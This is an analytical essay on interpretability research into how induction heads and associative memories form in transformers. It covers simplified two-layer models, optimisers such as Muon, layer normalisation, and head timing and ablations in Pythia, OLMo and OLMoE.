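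The masking experiment is more informative. The researchers discarded the gradients of a random 95% of samples in the window, leaving about 50 of the 1,024 in each batch, and the induction score still rose appreciably. Evidently a small random selection contains enough repetition to move the weights in the right direction.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that learning accumulates steadily and that the jump follows once the model has processed a critical number of tokens. The experiment supports steady accumulation better than it supports a critical token count. If the jump depended on the token count, discarding 95% of the samples should have slowed the process about twentyfold from then on, unless the model had already passed the critical number. Reddy's model and the near-stationary solutions fit the result more easily, because in both the timing depends on the state of the weights and the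 data can stay the same throughout. The masking result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It also doesn't test the theory of Lavie and colleagues, since the model had processed about a million samples before the masking began.

### How much of the jump is in the weights

A softmax can make the loss and the attention scores change suddenly even when the weights grow steadily. In Reddy's equations, steady growth is enough to produce a plateau, but the drop that follows is much slower than under gradient descent. If $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grew at constant rates from zero to their values at time 100 in the table above, the loss would still be about 3.1 at the halfway point. Its fall from 2.9 to 0.3 would take about 44% of the total time, compared with 5% under gradient descent.

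In this model, the softmax accounts for much of the delay, and the acceleration of the weights accounts for most of the steepness. The weights never jump, and $\gamma$ grows visibly from the start. But $\beta$ and $\alpha$ complete more than half of their growth in the last twentieth of the time, so a measure based on the weights would also show a rapid change, after a longer gradual rise.

The proportions could differ in a language model. Adam rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, which should reduce the acceleration, although Varre and colleagues also saw plateaus with Adam. The question is open for Pythia because the induction score that rose sharply measures attention after the softmax. Computing Olsson and colleagues' weight-based diagonal sum at the same closely spaced checkpoints would show how early the matching step begins to grow.

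## Which simplifications matter for real language models

The recall scores and gradient formulas come from a network that differs from a language model such as Pythia in at least nine ways. The table lists these differences and the closest thing to a test of each that Bietti and colleagues provide.

| Simplification | What it removes | Test or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random embeddings | Similar embeddings for related tokens | Trained in a fuller network |
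| One matrix for keys and queries | The product of two narrower matrices | Argument that the product stores the same pairs |
| Frozen value matrices | Learning what a head passes on | Trained in the fuller network |
| Linear feed-forward layer | Responses to combinations of inputs | Replaced in the fuller network |
| No layer normalisation | Rescaling of vectors to a standard length | Added to the fuller network; gradient formula |
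| One head per layer | Heads that share or duplicate a job | Attention patterns of a four-head network |
| Two layers | Additional routes through the network | None |
| Synthetic sequences | The variety of ordinary text | None |
| Simple gradient descent | Optimisers that rescale the gradient | None |

### A fuller network on the same task

In the fuller network, Bietti and colleagues trained all parameters, replaced the linear layer with a nonlinear feed-forward block, and normalised the input to each block. The loss, accuracy and recall scores changed during training much as they had in the simplified network. Because the embeddings kept changing, the matrices must have adapted to them while storing the same pairs.

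This is the best evidence that the simplified network isn't a special case. But it combines all the changes, so we can't tell what each one does, and two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The task also stayed the same, and because any character in it can be an output token, the network has less reason to learn similar embeddings for related characters than it would with ordinary text.

Freezing the value matrices may skip a learning step that takes time in other networks. A random value matrix already passes on every token in a distinct form, so the first layer only has to learn where to attend. The clamped networks also had to learn what to pass on, which is why supplying only the first layer's attention pattern hardly helped them. The recall scores don't measure this step.

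### Keys and queries as separate matrices

An ordinary attention head computes its scores with the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ each map the $d$-dimensional residual stream to a smaller space of $d'$ dimensions, where $d'$ is typically 32 for four heads and $d = 128$. Bietti and colleagues argue that such a product can store the same memory $W_* = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ as a single matrix can.

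Call the factors $U$ and $V$, with random initial values $U_0$ and $V_0$ whose entries have variance $1/d$. A gradient step on each factor produces matrices of the form

$$U = U_0 + \sum_i y_i (V_0 x_i)^\top, \qquad V = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

The first factor learns to turn the remapped input $V_0 x_i$ into $y_i$. The second learns to turn $x_i$ into $U_0^\top y_i$, which $U_0$ then approximately turns back into $y_i$. With the abbreviations $a_i = V_0 x_i$ and $c_i = U_0^\top y_i$, multiplying the factors and rescaling gives

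$$\frac{d}{2d'}\,UV = \frac{d}{2d'}\Big( U_0 V_0 + \sum_i y_i\, a_i^\top V_0 + \sum_i U_0\, c_i\, x_i^\top + \sum_{i,j} (a_i^\top c_j)\, y_i\, x_j^\top \Big).$$

The two middle terms each add about 1/2 to the score of a stored pair. The other two add only noise, because they compare vectors that went through two unrelated random matrices.

Narrower heads are noisier. For 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, the variance calculation used earlier for a single matrix predicts that scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of about 0.18 when $d' = 128$ and 0.26 when $d' = 32$, compared with 0.14 without the factorisation. After one training step, the head with $d' = 32$ is about as noisy as an unfactorised memory with 47 dimensions, where a few of the 65 lookups would fail. Further training could correct these errors.

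The argument covers what the factors can store but not how quickly they learn it. As in *How Transformers Get Rich*, small initial weights delay the learning of a product of two trained matrices. Halving those weights makes the first change in the product a quarter as large. This need not change the learning order, because the output memory of an ordinary head is also a product of two trained matrices and is delayed in the same way.

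### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation keeps the vectors in a network from growing too large. In the basic form that Bietti and colleagues analyse, it divides a vector by its length. If it acts on the output $Wx$ of a memory, the gradient depends on the direction of that output, $r = Wx / \|Wx\|$. With $e_k = \hat p_W(k \mid x) - p(k \mid x)$ as the prediction error for token $k$, the gradient is

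$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_x\left[ \frac{e_k}{\|Wx\|}\, \Big( w_U(k) - \big(r^\top w_U(k)\big)\, r \Big)\, x^\top \right].$$

The subtraction removes the part of $w_U(k)$ parallel to $Wx$. With a random initial matrix, the cosine between the two vectors is typically about 0.09, so 99.6% of the length of $w_U(k)$ remains. Once the pair is well stored and the cosine is 0.9, only 44% remains. Strong associations therefore grow more slowly, and Bietti and colleagues expect frequent and rare tokens to end up with more similar weights.

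They conclude that normalisation hardly affects the first gradient steps. This is reasonable for random initial matrices, but the calculations behind Theorem 3 start from zero matrices, where $Wx$ has no direction and the normalisation formula is undefined. In an actual transformer, this problem doesn't arise because normalisation usually acts on the residual stream, which contains the token embedding from the start.

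### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Theorem 3 uses plain gradient steps, and the experiments of Bietti and colleagues add only momentum and weight decay. Most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser, and some newer ones with Muon, which splits the gradient of each weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the nonzero strengths to one.

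If one pair makes up 5% of an associative memory's training data and another 0.05%, the first step of gradient descent strengthens the common pair a hundred times as much as the rare one. Muon strengthens both by nearly the same amount.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, analyse this difference for a single matrix that stores $K$ pairs with exactly orthogonal embeddings. They leave out Muon's momentum and start from zero. For a pair with frequency $p_j$, the loss after $t$ steps of size 1 is of order

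$$\frac{1}{p_j\, t} \ \text{ with gradient descent}, \qquad K e^{-(1+o(1))\,t} \ \text{ with Muon},$$

provided that the training labels contain no errors. Gradient descent needs a hundred times as many steps to reach the same loss on a pair that is a hundred times rarer. The formula for Muon does not contain the frequency at all. Muon should therefore reduce the gap between common and rare triggers, such as the lower-case and capital letters in the matching memory of Bietti and colleagues.

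The analysis has only one matrix, so it cannot establish the order in which several are learned, but it does suggest that the optimiser could change the timing. In the theorem's setting, the key-query matrices lag mainly because their gradients are tiny, and Muon would enlarge these gradients to the same scale as those of the output memory. But it would also enlarge uninformative gradients, so while the output memory is still random, the matching memory would take full-sized steps in mostly useless directions. The matching memory would still depend on the output memory, but the delay between them could be much shorter. Repeating the freezing experiment with Muon or Adam would test this directly.

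### What nonlinear feed-forward blocks add

In the simplified network, the linear feed-forward layer can do little besides store global bigrams. Nonlinear feed-forward blocks allow a different solution that can replace the induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. Each layer had an attention block and a nonlinear feed-forward block.

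The network can predict the next state with an induction head, which counts what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. This works for any chain. The network can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised transition probabilities. This second method needs fewer observations but fails on new chains.

Gibson and colleagues identified the parts involved by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The memorising solution requires both attention layers and both feed-forward blocks. The network builds a summary of the chain, which changes how later blocks respond to the current state. In the induction circuit, the queries, keys and values run mainly through the first feed-forward block, although an induction head doesn't need a feed-forward block.

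The number of training chains determines which solution the network learns. With few chains, it memorises them and never forms an induction head, while with many it forms an induction head and keeps it. In an intermediate range, it forms an induction head but replaces it with memorisation as training continues. The trigger-output task avoids this competition because its pairings are too varied to be worth memorising. Three fixed triggers alone allow $65^3 = 274{,}625$ combinations.

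The same experiments cast doubt on one reading of the top-down order. Early in training, the network predicts each state according to its frequency in the current sequence, as the Markov-chain networks of Edelman and colleagues did. An early output memory with uniform attention would produce this behaviour. In Gibson's network, however, the first attention layer computes the average and the first feed-forward block turns it directly into a prediction, so the second layer's output matrix is not responsible.

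The freezing experiment excluded this shortcut. With no feed-forward layer and a frozen first-layer output, only the second layer's output matrix could learn to turn tokens from the context into predictions. This is probably the most important simplification for the claim that the output memory comes first. The matching memory still needs a working output step to learn from, but in a full transformer the first signs of copying may come from somewhere else. The shortcut might also delay the output memory by removing some of the errors it would otherwise learn from.

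Gibson and colleagues also found that the first layer attends to the previous state in both the induction circuit and the final memorising solution. A previous-token head in a language model is therefore not enough evidence that an induction circuit is forming.

### More heads and more layers

The circuit is harder to locate when each layer has four heads. Bietti and colleagues found that one first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, while several second-layer heads shared the copying. Counting the pairs stored in any one matrix would then underestimate what the layer has learned.

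The important heads also differ from one training run to the next. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained the same 51-million-parameter transformer with six random seeds on children's stories that sometimes contained a secret code to be repeated later. All six networks learned to retrieve the code, but the measure used to find the responsible heads identified a different set each time. In one network, removing four first-layer heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing only the most important one lowered it to 60%.

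Additional layers can change both when copying appears and how the heads arise. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary transformers with grown ones, which start with few layers and repeatedly duplicate a block of them during training. In an image-labelling task that could be solved only from context, an ordinary 12-layer network learned later than both a 4-layer network and one grown from 4 to 12 layers, though all three eventually came close to 100% accuracy. Deeper networks may therefore take longer to learn than results from two-layer networks suggest.

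Kapl and colleagues then traced induction heads back through the training of language models grown by duplicating layers. Most of the strong heads descended from heads that already behaved like induction heads at an early stage of growth. Duplicating a layer copies its matrices and the pairs stored in them, so the later heads did not have to learn those pairs from scratch. The top-down order could apply at most to the earlier heads.

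### When induction heads form in pretrained models

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads appear within a short period early in training, together with a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in in-context learning. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined checkpoints of three larger models, each of which uses about a billion parameters for each token. One of them, OLMoE, has seven billion parameters in total.

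Each test sequence contained 256 random tokens, with a pair "A B" somewhere in the middle and a second "A" at the end. A head counted as an induction head if it gave "B" at least 50 times as much attention as a typical position. The table's milestone for previous-token heads uses a factor of 30.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint examined | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
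| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

The heads appear within the first 2% of training in all three models. The exact times are less reliable because the checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint. For Pythia, the main analysis has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate measurement in the same paper includes one at about 2.1 billion. By then, at least one head gave the right position 125 times the typical attention. The first induction head in Pythia 1B therefore formed well before the 6 billion tokens in the table.

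OLMo reaches its previous-token milestone much later than its induction milestone, but this doesn't establish the top-down order. The previous-token milestone requires thirty previous-token heads and an induction circuit needs only one, so the few heads that matter could have formed long before the milestone.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu timed the heads more finely, using 89 checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model. Xu measured how many independent directions each head's output covered, a number that rises when the output begins to depend on the content of the sequence. Induction heads passed a fixed threshold at step 840 on average, and previous-token heads at step 1,556. But the earliest heads of both kinds passed it at step 800, so the averages don't show which kind came first.

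These studies do not measure the order in which the three memories form. They track attention patterns or the variety of a head's outputs, and neither measure separates the matching memory from the previous-token memory or shows whether the output memory is already in place. One could test the output memory by taking a checkpoint from before the induction head forms and forcing the head that later becomes the induction head to attend to the right position. If this raised the logit of the token at that position, the output memory would have been learned before the attention pattern.

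Another difficulty is that the set of induction heads changes during training. In each of the three billion-parameter models, Xu found that only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set were in both. In OLMoE, the attention of the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the typical level to 3 times or less. One of these heads came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. Removing this head still lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only 4.8%.

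The two-head circuit has no role for a head that finds the earlier copy of the current token, because the circuit's matching step relies on information written by the previous-token head. Xu regards finding the earlier copy as part of the induction mechanism. Such a head might pass on the copy's position so that another head can attend to the next position. A single-head network can't show this kind of reorganisation. The evidence comes from one training run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way.

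### Removing previous-token heads

If language models use the two-head circuit, removing their previous-token heads should prevent copying. Xu tested this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* by setting these heads' outputs to zero on the same kind of test sequences.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
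| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Copying fell to zero or nearly zero in all three models, as expected from the circuit. But the evidence is weak. Accuracy was very low even before any heads were removed, with OLMo solving only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the previous-token heads.

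The comparison with random heads is also questionable. Its results are identical to those reported for a separate test that removed only three or four induction heads, so the random sets were probably smaller than the sets of previous-token heads. In a related test on Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36% depending on which heads were chosen, so a single random set is a poor baseline.

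The test also doesn't identify which previous-token heads supply the induction heads. OLMo's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so it can't supply the two of OLMo's three induction heads that are in earlier layers (2 and 4). Better controls would establish more firmly that the finished circuit needs its previous-token heads, but they wouldn't reveal the learning order, because any order would end with the same dependence.

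### Copying meaning instead of tokens

The memories in the simplified circuit connect each token with itself. A language model would often benefit from looser matches. For example, if a text contains "the physician smiled", the model might predict "smiled" after a later "the doctor".

Learned embeddings could provide some of this without a new mechanism. Suppose that "doctor" and "physician" have embeddings of length one with an overlap of 0.5, and that the matching memory stores each word with itself at equal weight. When the query is "doctor", a position marked with "doctor" scores $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, and a position marked with "physician" scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, because both stored pairs contribute. The related word gets 80% of the score of an exact match, while with random embeddings it would get almost nothing.

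The output memory could also store a pair of different tokens, such as an English word and its French translation, as easily as a word with itself. But as shown earlier, a linear memory can only add up the outputs for the individual inputs, so it has trouble when the right output depends on a combination of them. For example, whether to copy "dog" or translate it depends on the language of the current sentence, and the meaning of "hot dog" isn't the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog".

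Bietti and colleagues propose a nonlinear feed-forward block that stores sets:

$$F(x) = \sum_{(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{J})} v_{\mathcal{J}}\, \sigma\big(u_{\mathcal{I}}^\top x - b\big), \qquad u_{\mathcal{I}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}|}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} u_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is zero for negative inputs, and $b$ is a threshold. Two-word sets that share one word have an overlap of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates "hot dog" from "hot day". Larger sets are harder to tell apart. A set of ten components and a set of nine of them overlap by 0.95, and the remaining difference of 0.05 is smaller than the typical random overlap of 0.09 in 128 dimensions.

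To copy the meaning of a phrase, the network would need such a block before the previous-token step, so the first head has a meaning to pass on. That head would also have to find the end of the preceding phrase, which is not always one position back. Later layers would have to turn the copied meaning into a sequence of tokens. Bietti and colleagues leave open how gradient descent would learn nonlinear memories of this kind.

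Some heads in language models pass on something more abstract than a token. Function-vector heads transmit a representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Kapl and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that learning from examples in a prompt depends mainly on these heads and that many of them start out as induction heads. If so, the pairs that a matrix should store change during training, and this change would look like forgetting in a recall score based on the original pairs.
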